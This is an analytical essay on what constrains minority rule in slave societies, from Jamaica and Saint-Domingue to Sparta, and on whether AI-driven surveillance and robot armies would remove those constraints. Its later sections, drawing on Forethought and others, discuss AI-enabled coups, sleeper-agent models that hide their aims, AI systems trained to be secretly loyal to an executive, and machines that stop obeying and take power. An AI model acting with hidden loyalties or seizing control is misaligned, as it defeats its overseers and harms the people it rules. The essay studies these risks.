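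Fugitive slave cases were public and sometimes violent. In 1851 black residents of Christiana, Pennsylvania, resisted a Maryland slaveholder who had come for his runaways, and he was killed. In 1854 soldiers lined the streets of Boston while officers marched Anthony Burns to the ship that would take him back to Virginia. Many conservative Northerners who had accepted slavery at a distance turned against the Fugitive Slave Act after seeing it enforced. Also in 1854, a crowd in Milwaukee freed a fugitive named Joshua Glover from jail, and Wisconsin's supreme court declared the Act unconstitutional. Such rescues convinced Southerners that the North would not honor its constitutional duty to return fugitives. In its declaration of December 1860, South Carolina accused thirteen northern states by name of obstructing the return of fugitives, and gave this as a reason for seceding.

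South Carolina lost very few slaves to escape northward. Delaware, Maryland, Kentucky and Missouri were far more exposed, yet they stayed in the Union, where federal law still helped owners recover runaways. The planters who led secession were mostly not the ones losing slaves. They cared more about the territories and about an antislavery president, and they treated northern resistance to the Fugitive Slave Act as a sign of what such a president might do. Fugitives therefore worsened the quarrel but do not explain most of it. Slaves had been running away since the seventeenth century, and this seriously divided the states only after slavery had disappeared from half of them.

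### When danger unites and when it divides

An owner's choice after a revolt can be put in a simple inequality. He goes on supporting bondage while

V − L − S > X

How a slaveholder responds to a revolt depends on what he would get by giving slavery up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that his slaves are worth 100 to him if all stays quiet. A revolt raises his expected losses from future revolts to 30 and the amount he must spend on security to 20, so his slaves are now worth 50 to him. If he would get nothing for giving slavery up, he will pay the 20 and insist that his neighbours pay for security too, which makes him a dependable member of a protection pact. If Parliament offers him 60, he will take it and become an abolitionist.

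The Spartiates could not give up their position by selling, because nobody offered to buy the helots. Individual Jamaican planters in 1760 could sell their estates and slaves, but only to other planters, so the ruling group as a whole could not leave. By 1833 the British government was willing to compensate all the slaveholders at once with taxpayers' money.

Danger also unites people best when they share it. Whites on a Jamaican estate risked their lives in a revolt, while an owner in Bristol risked only his income and most members of Parliament risked nothing. This fits Slater's view that a threat has to reach elites themselves. Shared danger can't be the whole explanation, though. Free people of both colours in the northern plain of Saint-Domingue faced the same fires in 1791, and the assembly in Le Cap still refused to discuss equality, even though the whites were frightened enough to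 see that they needed allies.

Who paid for the soldiers also mattered. For a British taxpayer with no slaves, V is zero and a revolt brings only expense. Planters who could count on British troops had less reason to compromise, because someone else would pay part of the bill if their refusal provoked a revolt. According to Leon-Ablan, Jamaica's military spending rose steeply in 1831–32, and responsibility for it then passed to Britain. Reckord concludes that the rebels had shown some people in authority that keeping slavery could be more dangerous and expensive than ending it. That argument would have had much less force in Sparta, where the people who had to control the helots also lived on the helots' grain.

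These conditions fit the cases fairly well, but they come from the same handful of cases. Nobody has tested them on others.

### What remains of "binding"

Elite cohesion could decide whether slavery lasted even when the enslaved had weakened that cohesion. In the same way, the oven in the bakery described earlier limits the number of loaves even if the baker's creditors keep him from buying a bigger one.

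The earlier inequality, with the same invented numbers, shows how this might work. Suppose resistance grows, so that 12 per cent of the enslaved can rise at once instead of 10 per cent.

| Situation | Share of the free acting together | Insurgents the rulers can match | Insurgents they face | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before resistance grows | 60% | 30,000 | 20,000 | Rule holds |
| It grows and cohesion stays the same | 60% | 30,000 | 24,000 | Rule holds |
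| It grows and unites the free | 80% | 40,000 | 24,000 | Rule holds more easily |
| It grows and divides them | 40% | 20,000 | 24,000 | Rule fails |

The extra resistance is the same in the last three rows, but the rulers fall only when it divides them. Cohesion is therefore the binding constraint in the strict sense. The enslaved still helped decide the result, because nothing would have changed without them.

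The word "binding" can therefore still describe the limit that the rulers reached, but it doesn't establish who pushed them there. Anyone who uses it to rank the masters' quarrels above the slaves' resistance is counting part of the effect of resistance as an effect of cohesion.

The part resistance played in dividing rulers varied from case to case. In Saint-Domingue, it was small in the quarrels of 1790 and large in the emancipations of 1793. In the United States, the split had other and probably larger causes. The objection is therefore right about some of the most important events but wrong as a general account. Resistance could also strengthen the rulers, as it did in Jamaica after 1760. Because it could have either effect, resistance cannot by itself explain why slavery ended when it did.

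### Whether the vote of 1833 was a split

Whether the British abolition of slavery counts as a split depends on who belonged to the ruling group. British voters and soldiers helped keep Caribbean slaves in bondage, since their taxes and regiments supported the planters. By the standard applied to Northerners in the United States, they were members of the ruling group. When Parliament stopped helping the planters keep slaves in 1833, the group therefore split along regional lines, as defined here.

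The colonists and Britain split only in 1833. The colonists talked of leaving the empire in 1831, but British regulars still helped them put down the revolt that winter. The rulers were quarrelling, but they were still united when they defeated the revolt.

The split was also mild. The planters' lobby helped draft the legislation, and the owners accepted compensation. The Act freed some 800,000 people in stages, and they had to keep working for their former masters until 1838. *Improper and Almost Rebellious Conduct*, an article on the legal politics of the enslaved, points out that the Act also confirmed Parliament's sovereignty over everyone in the British dominions.

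That makes 1833 a poor example of breakdown, even though slavery ended for good. The ruling group as a whole still had the ships and soldiers to hold the colonies, and it chose to end slavery in return for a payment to some of its own members. The earlier table of breakdowns leaves out Guadeloupe's emancipation by decree in 1794, and it should leave out the British colonies too. The British case is better evidence that revolts could make slavery too expensive to be worth defending, and the claim about cohesion does not cover bondage ending that way.

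## Which constraints automated enforcement would loosen

Every regime described so far relied on people to watch, guard and fight for it. Patrol riders, warship crews and others who did this work could refuse it, desert, or ask for something in return. Automated enforcement means surveillance, policing and armed force that machines carry out in place of those people. By late 2026 machines were doing a good deal of this work. The evidence comes from a war between two states, police and security services, freelance work and a dispute over a government contract, and none of it comes from a slave society.

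### The argument that rulers would need nobody

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organization that studies advanced AI, makes the fullest case that machines could free rulers from dependence on their followers. Much like Hume's remark about the sultan and his mamluks, it starts from the premise that even dictators rely on others. They need soldiers to use force, officials to govern and a broad workforce to run the economy. All these people can refuse to help, so a ruler's dependence on them spreads power through society.

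AI could end that dependence if three things happened. AI systems would have to do these jobs at least as well as people. Institutions would have to adopt them. Armies might do so because their rivals had, and governments might do so to save money or get more obedient staff. And somebody would have to build the systems to obey one person or a small group. A ruler could then break a strike by replacing the strikers, and could also replace the supporters who had put him in power. The report is mainly about coups, but this part of the argument applies just as much to keeping power.

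Forethought expects pressure to make machines follow the law rather than obey leaders unconditionally by default, but it worries that leaders will get around this. In one of its scenarios, officials rush robot soldiers into service during a crisis. Engineers have trained the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody has settled which takes priority when the two conflict.

The claim about the past is sound, and the slaveholders' reliance on patrollers, perioikoi and garrisons supports it. The rest is a forecast. Forethought says the danger depends on AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, and that the loyal workforce also requires armies and governments to deploy it. It gives no probability for either. It does establish that if machines could do everything followers do, and reliably obeyed one person, followers could no longer constrain that person by withholding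 their cooperation.

### Guards and soldiers

The war in Ukraine offers the best evidence on armed machines. Russia has far more men, and *We don't have infantry* (Livingstone, 2026) reported that by February 2026 machines were increasingly holding Ukraine's front line. Most ground robots carry supplies out and wounded soldiers back. The robots completed 7,511 such missions in January and 25,143 in August, according to Ukrainian Defence Ministry figures cited in *Ukraine's ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026).

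Some robots are already used in combat. *Not 300 but almost* (Amir, 2026) describes a remotely controlled robot that held a position for 45 days, two days at a time. North of Dobropillya, in the Donetsk region, three aerial drones and two ground robots, all controlled by human operators, killed a five-man Russian squad without troops having to attack it (Noone, 2026, *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line*). In the autumn, Ukraine sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines without any soldiers, and Russian drones defeated them (Axe, 2026, *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*).

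These machines let an army put fewer people in the most dangerous places. In the earlier inequality, they raise k, the number of opponents each armed supporter can match. A planter class with such equipment could presumably have kept control with fewer armed men, though the reports don't show how many operators, mechanics and drivers support each robot.

The reports from Ukraine also describe war, which is a poor guide to policing. A drone that kills everyone in a building is little use to a master who needs them to work. Slave patrols mostly had to stop people, search them and return them alive, and nothing reported from Ukraine shows robots doing that.

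A drone operator can refuse an order, just as a rifleman can, but his commander needs the consent of fewer people, can choose them more carefully, and can keep them far from anyone they kill. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an essay on the discussion site GreaterWrong, describes the old imperial practice of recruiting police from a different ethnic group, so that resentment would make them more willing to be brutal. The essay suggests that autonomous weapons would allow this on a much larger scale.

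In 2026, Iran's government had automated surveillance but still depended on men willing to use force for it. It had installed AI cameras to catch women who broke the rules on covering their hair. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) note in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that the cameras did not stop millions of people from protesting in all 31 provinces in January. The government survived by using live ammunition and foreign Shia militias, much as Xenophon's despot relied on hired foreigners. The crackdown may have killed more than thirty thousand people.

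The history of slavery is strong evidence that rulers can control a hostile population without legitimacy. Jamaica's planters held a hostile majority for almost 180 years with terror and a dense presence of armed men. One commenter on *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* argues that a ruler with robots would still need legitimacy, because no number of them could secure a mine against a truly hostile population unless he was willing to kill or drive out the inhabitants. The commenter is right that such control takes constant presence, but machines might one day supply it.

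### Obedience without loyalty

In *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), Scott Veitch, a legal scholar in Hong Kong, expects autonomous AI to make authoritarian states less secure. States keep their servants obedient through fear of punishment and through loyalty, honour and commitment to a cause. Veitch argues that an AI agent responds to neither. No court can meaningfully try or jail it, and it can relocate or multiply very quickly. It can imitate loyalty, but in human terms this would be "no loyalty at all".

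All of that may be true without making machines disobedient, just as a musket works without loyalty. Rulers needed loyalty and fear because their followers had purposes of their own, which is why Spartan citizens watched one another so closely. Rulers would not need to threaten a machine that had no such purposes. In *Why technology favors tyranny*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari (2019) drew the opposite lesson to Veitch's, writing that AI is frightening because it "will probably always obey its human masters, and never rebel".

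Veitch therefore also needs to show that autonomous AI will develop in ways its owners can neither predict nor correct, but he asserts this more than he demonstrates it. Forethought gives more concrete reasons for the worry. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide their aims until they have a chance to act on them, although in 2025 such deception was still basic and easy to detect. A more capable system might help a ruler take power and then take it from him. It might also secretly serve its developer, or a hacker might gain control of it.

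Such failures could hit thousands of machines on the same day, because machines that share the same software also share its flaws. Soldiers, by contrast, usually desert in ones and twos, or by regiments, and their commanders often see it coming. Forethought raises the possibility of simultaneous failure for armies that equip themselves in a hurry from a single source.

Harari's interview with Spotmedia, *AI is not all good news for dictators*, also supports Veitch's conclusion. He argues that dictatorships are far more vulnerable to algorithmic takeover than democracies. An AI that learned to manipulate an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the courts and the state governors. A dictator has removed such obstacles, so an AI that controlled him would control a great deal. Replacing followers with machines may therefore trade many small risks of disobedience for a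 single large one, whose size is still unknown.

### The cost of watching

AI greatly reduces the money and labour that mass surveillance takes, according to research reviewed by Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) in *From Democracies to Autocracies*. They compared six systems in use in six countries, including American number-plate readers, British facial-recognition vans and China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform. They found that weak compliance by users can cancel out human oversight. A rule that a person must approve each decision preserves that person's power to refuse only if they sometimes use it. Sania and colleagues relied on public documents about secretive systems, and chose systems that had such documents, so their study cannot show how common the problem is.

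Predicting who will become an opponent is harder than watching what people do. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that any system for finding future opponents needs a threshold, a score above which it labels someone a risk. The lower the threshold, the more real opponents the system catches, but the more innocent people it also labels, who then have a grievance. They argue that better software can shift this trade-off but cannot remove it.

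The difficulty is greatest when opponents are rare. The share of flagged people who are real threats is

s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b))

where b is the proportion of real threats in the population, s is the chance that the system flags a real one, and f is the chance that it flags an innocent person. Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine a million people, ten of whom are real threats, and a system that is 99 per cent accurate. It catches nearly all ten, but it also flags about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one in a thousand of those flagged is a threat. Human checkers can sort through the list, but then the state loses the speed and scale it wanted from the machine.

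People also adapt, by using coded language or leaving their phones at home, and officials distort the data to please their superiors. China's health codes, which controlled movement during the pandemic, sent some people into quarantine by mistake. Officials also abused them. In 2022, officials in Henan reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to keep them from travelling to a protest. Anger at such controls helped cause demonstrations that November, and the government abruptly relaxed the rules in December. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this cycle of tightening and sudden loosening "threshold whiplash".

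The arithmetic of false alarms is a weaker barrier than they suggest. They write that no amount of processing power can change it, but a second, independent check of the same accuracy would cut the 10,000 false alarms to 100, and a third would cut them to one. Real checks are not independent, since a man out at night to visit his wife may look suspicious to all three. But if AI agents learn to investigate each case as a detective would, the need for human investigators could largely disappear. Adaptation and bad data are more durable obstacles.

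False alarms would also constrain a slaveholding regime less than a modern autocrat, who needs most citizens to stay quiet and some to support him. Masters already treated the whole enslaved population as suspect. About 200 people, out of some 425,000 slaves in Saint-Domingue, met on 14 August 1791 to plan the revolt there. A system that was 99 per cent accurate would have flagged 198 of them and about 4,250 others. Planters could have locked up everyone on that list, roughly 1 per cent of the enslaved, and lost far less than they did in the revolt. But they would have had to trust the list, and they did not believe the one informer they had.

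Everyday control is even easier to automate. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI can reliably identify a known person in a controlled setting. Slave patrols did much the same when they checked whether people on the road had permission to be there. Cameras and trackers could now do most of this work, although someone would still have to capture runaways.

### The need for labour

Masters could not kill or lock up all the people who fed them. Slaves needed tools, and some needed enough freedom of movement to drive coaches and carry messages. That freedom helped the conspirators of 1791. Slaves could also withdraw their labour, as Du Bois argued they did in the Civil War.

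AI has begun to replace paid computer work. The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., October 2025) tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. Agents have become much more capable since, but a client would still need someone to tell the good results from the bad.

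The index covers only work that a freelancer can deliver over the internet, whereas slaves and helots cut cane, picked cotton and grew barley. For such work, Forethought cites a rough estimate by the writer Benjamin Todd that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, which mass production might bring below $1. It adds that robots need significant technical progress to match people at every task. In 2026, a ruling group that lived off farm workers would still need them, while one that lived off clerks would need fewer of them.

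If rulers stopped needing the people they ruled, bondage would lose its purpose. Rulers might then let people go, since holding them would bring only expense, or they might come to see them purely as a danger. A planter who killed his slaves ruined himself, which gave the enslaved some protection even from masters who hated them. One commenter thought that robots could secure a mine only by killing or expelling the inhabitants, and a ruler who didn't need the inhabitants would lose much less by doing so. The historical cases can't show which course rulers would take, because all those ruling groups lived off the people they held.

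Forethought expects a milder form of the same change in ordinary states. Governments funded by oil revenue tend to be less accountable than those funded by their citizens' taxes. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies would likewise have less reason to care whether its citizens prospered.

### The people who supply the machines

Automated enforcement adds AI companies to the groups whose cooperation rulers need. A company that supplies an AI model can write limits into the contract and train the model to refuse certain tasks, whereas a gunsmith had no say in how a planter used his musket.

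The AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over such limits in 2026. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which follows the court's opinion, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth directed his department in January to add an "any lawful use" term to its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk. Three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products out of its systems within 180 days.

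On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The court found "ample support" for the decision, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority accepted the department's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems presented a national security risk covered by a 2018 procurement law.

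On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with a California federal court's ruling on a parallel designation (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). It also argues that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) argues that the full court will probably take the case because it has overturned three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

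The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how much a supplier can withhold, although a contract dispute in a country with working courts is very different from minority rule over a captive population. Forethought had recommended writing safeguards into contracts, partly because a government cannot alter a supplier's terms on its own. The Pentagon could not make Anthropic change its terms, so it gave up the product. The Spartans similarly gave up outside help when they sent the Athenians home from Mount Ithome.

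The dispute also shows how a state can press a supplier. Anthropic lost a major customer and faced months in court, and other companies will have noticed. A refusal limits the state only if no other capable supplier will accept its terms. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that very few companies control the most advanced models, so a joint refusal would be powerful, but a government would have few people to win over. They also note that many open models are widely available. A ruler can run such a model on his own computers without its maker's cooperation. Suppliers therefore have the most power where the best open models are not good enough for the job.

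### Outside powers

Foreign armies and money did much to decide the outcome in Saint-Domingue and Messenia. Automated enforcement gives a ruling group no general protection against them, because other states can have machines too, as the 28 Ukrainian robots faced Russian drones. Allies could also send machines where they once sent regiments, and yellow fever, which destroyed Leclerc's army, would not affect them.

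Reliance on machines would also give foreigners new ways to interfere. Anastasopoulos and Lian observe that a few firms, most prominently NVIDIA, dominate the market for advanced chips. A regime that imported its chips would depend on the governments that control their export. Veitch stresses that hackers can attack a state from anywhere. The Thebans had to march into Laconia to break Spartan power, but an enemy that found a flaw in a regime's drones might disable them without crossing the border.

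Forethought describes one possible exception. If AI progress became very fast, the leading country might gain enough of an advantage for its rulers to dominate every other state. They would then face no outside threat, and would be much more dangerous to everyone else.

### Constraint by constraint

| Constraint | Loosened now | Loosened if the technology advances further | Untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
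| Number of armed supporters | Fewer soldiers in exposed positions | Few or no operators, drivers and mechanics | |
| Their willingness to obey | Slightly, since commanders can select a smaller group | Largely, if weapons need no operator and prove reliable | |
| Cost of watching | Tracking known people | Investigating suspects without human checkers | Evasion by the watched |
| Need for labour | Some work on computers | Farming, building and other physical work | |
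| Outside powers | | Only for the rulers of a country far ahead of all others | For everyone else |
| Suppliers (a new constraint) | Where open models are good enough | If rulers can build and maintain their own machines | Dependence on imported chips, for most states |

Automation is reducing the number of people needed for enforcement before it removes the need for their willingness, which could make the remaining people more important for a time. One man staying at home made no difference to a colony with thousands of militiamen, but if two hundred operators ran all of a regime's drones, twenty who refused might leave whole districts unguarded. Rulers would know this, and they could afford to pay so few people very well and could watch them closely.

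## Whether the rulers' cohesion would be the last constraint

Suppose that rulers had machines that could hold a population down without human guards, and that they did not need the labour of the people they ruled. No regime has such machines in 2026, but rulers in this position would escape most of the limits that slaveholders faced. The question is what could still end their power.

The rulers' cohesion might be the only limit left, because the people who controlled the machines could still turn against each other. Cohesion might also stop mattering if one person controlled everything or if each faction had enough machines of its own. Foreign states or faulty machines might limit even united rulers. The answer depends largely on whether the question is about the rulers' safety or their subjects' freedom.

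### Falling out over the machines

The argument that cohesion would still matter has three premises: someone must decide what the machines do, more than one person will share that control or be able to seize it, and people who share power sometimes turn on one another.

Plenty of evidence supports the last premise. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 316 dictators who lost power between 1946 and 2008 in ways their constitutions did not provide for, and he could establish how 303 of them fell.

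| How they lost power | Dictators | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coup | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Resignation under public pressure to democratize | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik counts any forced removal by regime insiders as a coup, whether or not soldiers carry it out, so Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 is included. By these figures, a dictator was far more likely to be overthrown by regime insiders than by a popular uprising.

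Coups then became rarer. In *Autocrats now more vulnerable to being ousted by revolt*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2014) extended Svolik's data to 2012 and found that coups accounted for about half of all autocrats' exits in the 1960s and 1970s, but under 10 per cent in the last decade they studied. Their totals include autocrats who died in office or left lawfully, so the shares are not comparable with Svolik's. In *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, they suggest two reasons for the decline, neither of which implies that elites were getting on better: there were fewer military regimes, where coups are the usual way of changing leaders, and Western governments had begun to suspend aid after coups.

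The decline has not happened everywhere. Yekple and Mitkov (2026), in *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups*, report eleven coups in Africa between 2020 and 2025. Worldwide, the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 472 successful coups and 408 failed attempts from 1945 to early 2026, so plotters who acted succeeded slightly more than half the time.

Only forecasts support the premise that several people would share control of the machines. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on AI systems that companies use internally, lists people with privileged access to the system, people with rogue access, and the AI itself as those who might carry out an AI-enabled coup. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds a country's foreign enemies, staff at the companies that build an automated army, and leaders already in office. On these forecasts, a ruler who had dismissed his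 soldiers would still face possible threats from quite a few people.

### The guardianship dilemma

A force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him, a problem political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. Svolik writes that when dictatorships rely on soldiers for repression, the soldiers can demand money, privileges and a say in policy once they become indispensable. Tunisia's president Ben Ali, who had himself come to power in a coup, kept his army small and poorly equipped for this reason.

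McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, think the usual version of the dilemma leaves something out. A general who overthrows the ruler inherits the ruler's enemies and has to beat them too. In their model, an army with resources m has a chance m/(m + x) of beating an opponent of strength x. Set the ruler's own defences at 1 and assume a general of ordinary competence. He rebels when

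m/(m + T) × [m/(m + 1) − b] > c

T is the strength of the outside threat, foreign or domestic. b is what the general gets under the present ruler, as a share of what he would get as ruler, and c is the cost of attempting a coup. In an invented example, m is 3, b is 0.5 and c is 0.1. If the threat is weak, with T at 1, the left side is 0.19 and the general rebels, but if T is 6, it is 0.08 and he stays loyal.

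A serious threat therefore makes the army loyal, provided the ruler knows how serious it is and can set the general's resources and rewards accordingly. The general becomes dangerous when he knows more about the threat than the ruler. A ruler who believes T is 6 may think it safe to give his general an army of 3, but if the general has learned that T is really 1, he will use the army against the ruler.

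Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, argues that a competent army stays loyal to a regime only against a radical movement that threatens the regime's whole elite. A slave revolt was usually such a movement, and a militia colonel could not expect to keep his estate if it won. Slaveholders may therefore have been able to rely on their armed forces.

Machines that made the ruled harmless would remove this reason for loyalty. With T at zero, the left side of the inequality rises to 0.25, so the machines' commander has more reason to rebel than before. This is an inference from a model of human generals. An obvious objection is that a ruler with nothing to fear from his subjects can keep fewer machines, and if m falls to 1, the commander no longer gains from a coup. But the ruler would then be poorly protected against foreign armies.

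In other ways automation would ease the dilemma. Rulers would not have to pay robots or give them a share of the spoils. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how AI could erode human influence, describes how security forces can check a government by overthrowing it or letting it fall, and by refusing particular orders. Automation weakens both checks. In Romania in 1989, for example, robots would presumably have kept using force against protesters. Svolik recounts that the army stopped, and that Nicolae Ceauşescu was under arrest within three days.

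But soldiers can also refuse to join a plot against the ruler. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, as long as the rest of the army did not intervene. Even those few battalions had to agree to take part. With an automated army, one person with the right credentials might need nobody's agreement. Automation would thus protect a ruler from his rank and file but make him more vulnerable to the few people who could command or reprogram the machines.

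Rulers have long tried to prevent coups by dividing their forces. According to Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions about How to Prevent Coups D'état*, an interview with the political scientist Erica De Bruin, coups are less likely to succeed where presidential guards or militarized police are outside the army's command. Forethought similarly recommends that democratic governments buy military AI from several suppliers and let no one person direct enough of it to stage a coup. A regime that divided its military AI this way would be harder to seize all at once, but if its leaders quarreled, each side would already have an army.

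### The rulers' danger and the freedom of the ruled

The claim that minority rule broke down when the rulers divided conflates two questions: what endangers the people in power, and what frees the people under them. Svolik's figures are relevant to the first question. They cover the falls of individual dictators, and a dictatorship often continues after its dictator falls.

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that democracy followed 45 per cent of successful revolts between 1946 and 2012, but only 10 per cent of successful coups. If those rates held for the dictators' falls that Svolik counted, 205 coups would have produced about 20 democracies, and 32 uprisings about 14. Part of the gap may exist because protest topples dictators mainly in countries where democracy already had better prospects. Democracy is also not the same as emancipation. Still, these are probably the best figures available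 on whether the ruled gain when their rulers turn against each other, and they suggest that the ruled usually do not.

Whether rulers held on to power and whether they freed the people they enslaved have sometimes been separate questions. At Samarra, rival troops murdered one caliph after another while the slaves in the marshes remained enslaved. Cleomenes overthrew the ephors but freed no helots until a foreign army threatened him. In 1833, by contrast, Parliament freed some 800,000 people without endangering itself.

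A strong elite can even make life worse for the ruled by constraining the leader. Kaire (2026), in *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, studies dictatorships that opened up their economies. He argues that where party bosses and generals could threaten a coup, leaders reassured them by repressing outsiders who might have gained from the reforms. Mexico's presidents, for example, cracked down on an opposition they had long tolerated.

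In slave societies, a split among the rulers could free the ruled because it left posts empty or because one side needed recruits. Both mechanisms depended on the rulers' need for people. The people in charge of the machines could also split, but that shows only that they would have to fear one another, not that anyone else would gain.

### A ruler with no elite

Cohesion cannot constrain a ruling group with only one member. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that a dictator whose machines ran the state and put down uprisings would need no coalition. Forethought thinks such a ruler might act entirely as he pleased.

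Some dictators have come fairly close to this without machines. Svolik calls them established autocrats, men who have gathered so much power that their allies can no longer credibly threaten them. They mostly lose power for reasons unrelated to those allies. A foreign occupier brought down Saddam Hussein, a popular uprising brought down Muammar Qaddafi, and Joseph Stalin died of a stroke. A ruler with loyal machines would have less to fear from an uprising, so the remaining threats to his rule would be foreign armies and his own death.

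That position is hard to reach. Someone has to build and deploy the machines, and until then the ruler depends on people who can see what he is doing. Svolik considers established autocracy possible but rare, because at each step the allies may rebel. If they hold back, it is because they cannot be sure what the dictator is planning or whether a rebellion would work. The prospect of machines replacing the elite would give its members unusually good reason to act early and the ruler unusually good reason to hide his plans.

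New industries can help a leader deal with the established elite. Kaire notes that Xi Jinping has put a close ally in charge of the commission that oversees China's AI sector, and that the state has promoted AI firms that share his priorities while disciplining more independent entrepreneurs. If these firms owe their success to him, he can rely on their support. Kaire does not think anyone yet knows the extent of this.

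A ruler who won power with machines would also lack a source of stability that has helped some regimes last. Meng and Paine argue in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability* that regimes founded in rebellion are usually very durable because rebel leaders had to delegate to their commanders during a long war, and both sides learned to trust the arrangement. A ruler who relied on machines would have delegated to nobody. That would not matter while the machines worked, but he would have few allies if they stopped.

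He also might not be alone. He could not personally inspect an army's software, so he would have to rely on engineers or on AI systems that engineers had built. Forethought describes how an executive at an AI company might order the company's systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive, and to have each generation pass that loyalty on, until secretly loyal machines reached the army. A head of state in this position would think he had no elite, even though the executive could remove him at any time.

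The ruler will eventually die, but his regime may not end with him. Forethought raises the possibility that AI systems could keep pursuing a ruler's aims far into the future. If they could not, his heirs might fight over the machines, which would split the ruling group into factions again.

### Factions that can each rule alone

The earlier worked example can be extended to show what might happen if the ruling group split and each side had machines. It had 10,000 armed free people, who could together match 50,000 insurgents, and 200,000 enslaved adults, of whom 20,000 could rise at once. In the extended version, machines replace the armed free people and can match 100,000 insurgents. The numbers are still invented, and the argument rests on this arithmetic, not on any study of automated forces.

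| Ruling force, split into equal halves | Insurgents each half can match | Insurgents it faces | Share it can spare to fight the other half | What 20,000 recruits would add to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 armed free people | 25,000 | 20,000 | 20% | 80% |
| Machines that match 100,000 | 50,000 | 20,000 | 60% | 40% |
| Machines that match 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 20,000 | 96% | 4% |

Half of the armed free could just hold all the enslaved by itself, but only if it kept four-fifths of its strength at home. Half of the machines could do the same with two-fifths of their strength at home. If neither side gives up its hold on the enslaved, the split would determine which side rules but would not free anyone.

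The enslaved would also lose value as allies. The commissioners at Cap Français offered freedom in 1793 because they were losing and needed men. A faction with enough machines needs no soldiers, and by assumption it needs no workers, so it has no reason to offer freedom in return for support. Some human factions made no such offer either, as on Curaçao and in Demerara in 1795.

One reply is that machines fighting a rival faction cannot also guard the enslaved. A faction that kept two-fifths of its machines at home would send a force of 30,000 against a rival that might send all 50,000. Fear of losing would push both sides to send their guards to fight, which would give the enslaved a chance to rebel. The Confederacy faced a similar problem when it sent its white men to the front.

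The arithmetic also weakens the point about bidding. If two factions are evenly matched at 50,000 each, 20,000 recruits would give either a large advantage, and the side that feared defeat would be tempted to offer them freedom. The ruled are useless as allies only if the machines are overwhelmingly strong, not merely strong enough to hold them down. In the bottom row of the table, guarding the enslaved takes 4 per cent of each side's strength and recruiting them would add 4 per cent, so neither reply is strong.

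Much therefore depends on how far the machines outmatch people, and on what people could still contribute. Insurgents who knew the country might be more useful to a faction as scouts or saboteurs than as fighters, but machines might do that work better too.

A faction could want allies for reasons other than strength. Some of its members might think bondage wrong, or it might hope that foreign governments would recognize the side that ended it. But people whom a faction frees out of conscience or for its reputation have nothing to bargain with. The Swiss of Saint-Domingue had fought for the free people of colour and still could not stop their allies from deporting them once peace came, and recruits whom nobody had needed would be in a weaker position than they were.

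### Foreign states, failures and disobedient machines

United rulers with perfect control of their machines might still face a stronger state. American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid in January 2026. Foreign intervention accounts for only 16 of the 303 falls from power in Svolik's count, but it threatens established autocrats in a way that coups do not.

What a foreign power does for the ruled depends on what it wants. The Thebans made Messenia independent but left the helots of Laconia under Spartan rule. Kaire thinks Maduro's removal may give the remaining insiders in Venezuela more influence, and that further economic reform could then make repression worse.

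Technical failure would have to be very widespread to end the control of united rulers. In the worked example, they stay in control until they lose more than 80 per cent of their machines, although a flaw in shared software might disable that many at once. The failure would also have to last. The conspirators of August 1791 met and planned before they rose, and working surveillance would have prevented much of that. People who had never been able to organize would need time to discover that nobody was watching, and the rulers would use that time to make repairs.

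The ruled could in principle overcome the machines by numbers. Half of the enslaved adults would have to rise together to match the undivided machines, and a quarter to match one faction's share. In the Saint-Domingue revolt, which was exceptionally successful, between one in twenty and one in five slaves had joined the insurgents' camps by the end of September 1791. Veitch expects AI to increase the number of people willing to resist, since it will leave authoritarian states with many redundant and disaffected citizens, but he does not explain how they would overcome the machines.

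Machines that stopped obeying would endanger the rulers most. But a system that took power from its ruler would control the people he had ruled rather than free them, and the history of slavery is no guide to how it would treat them.

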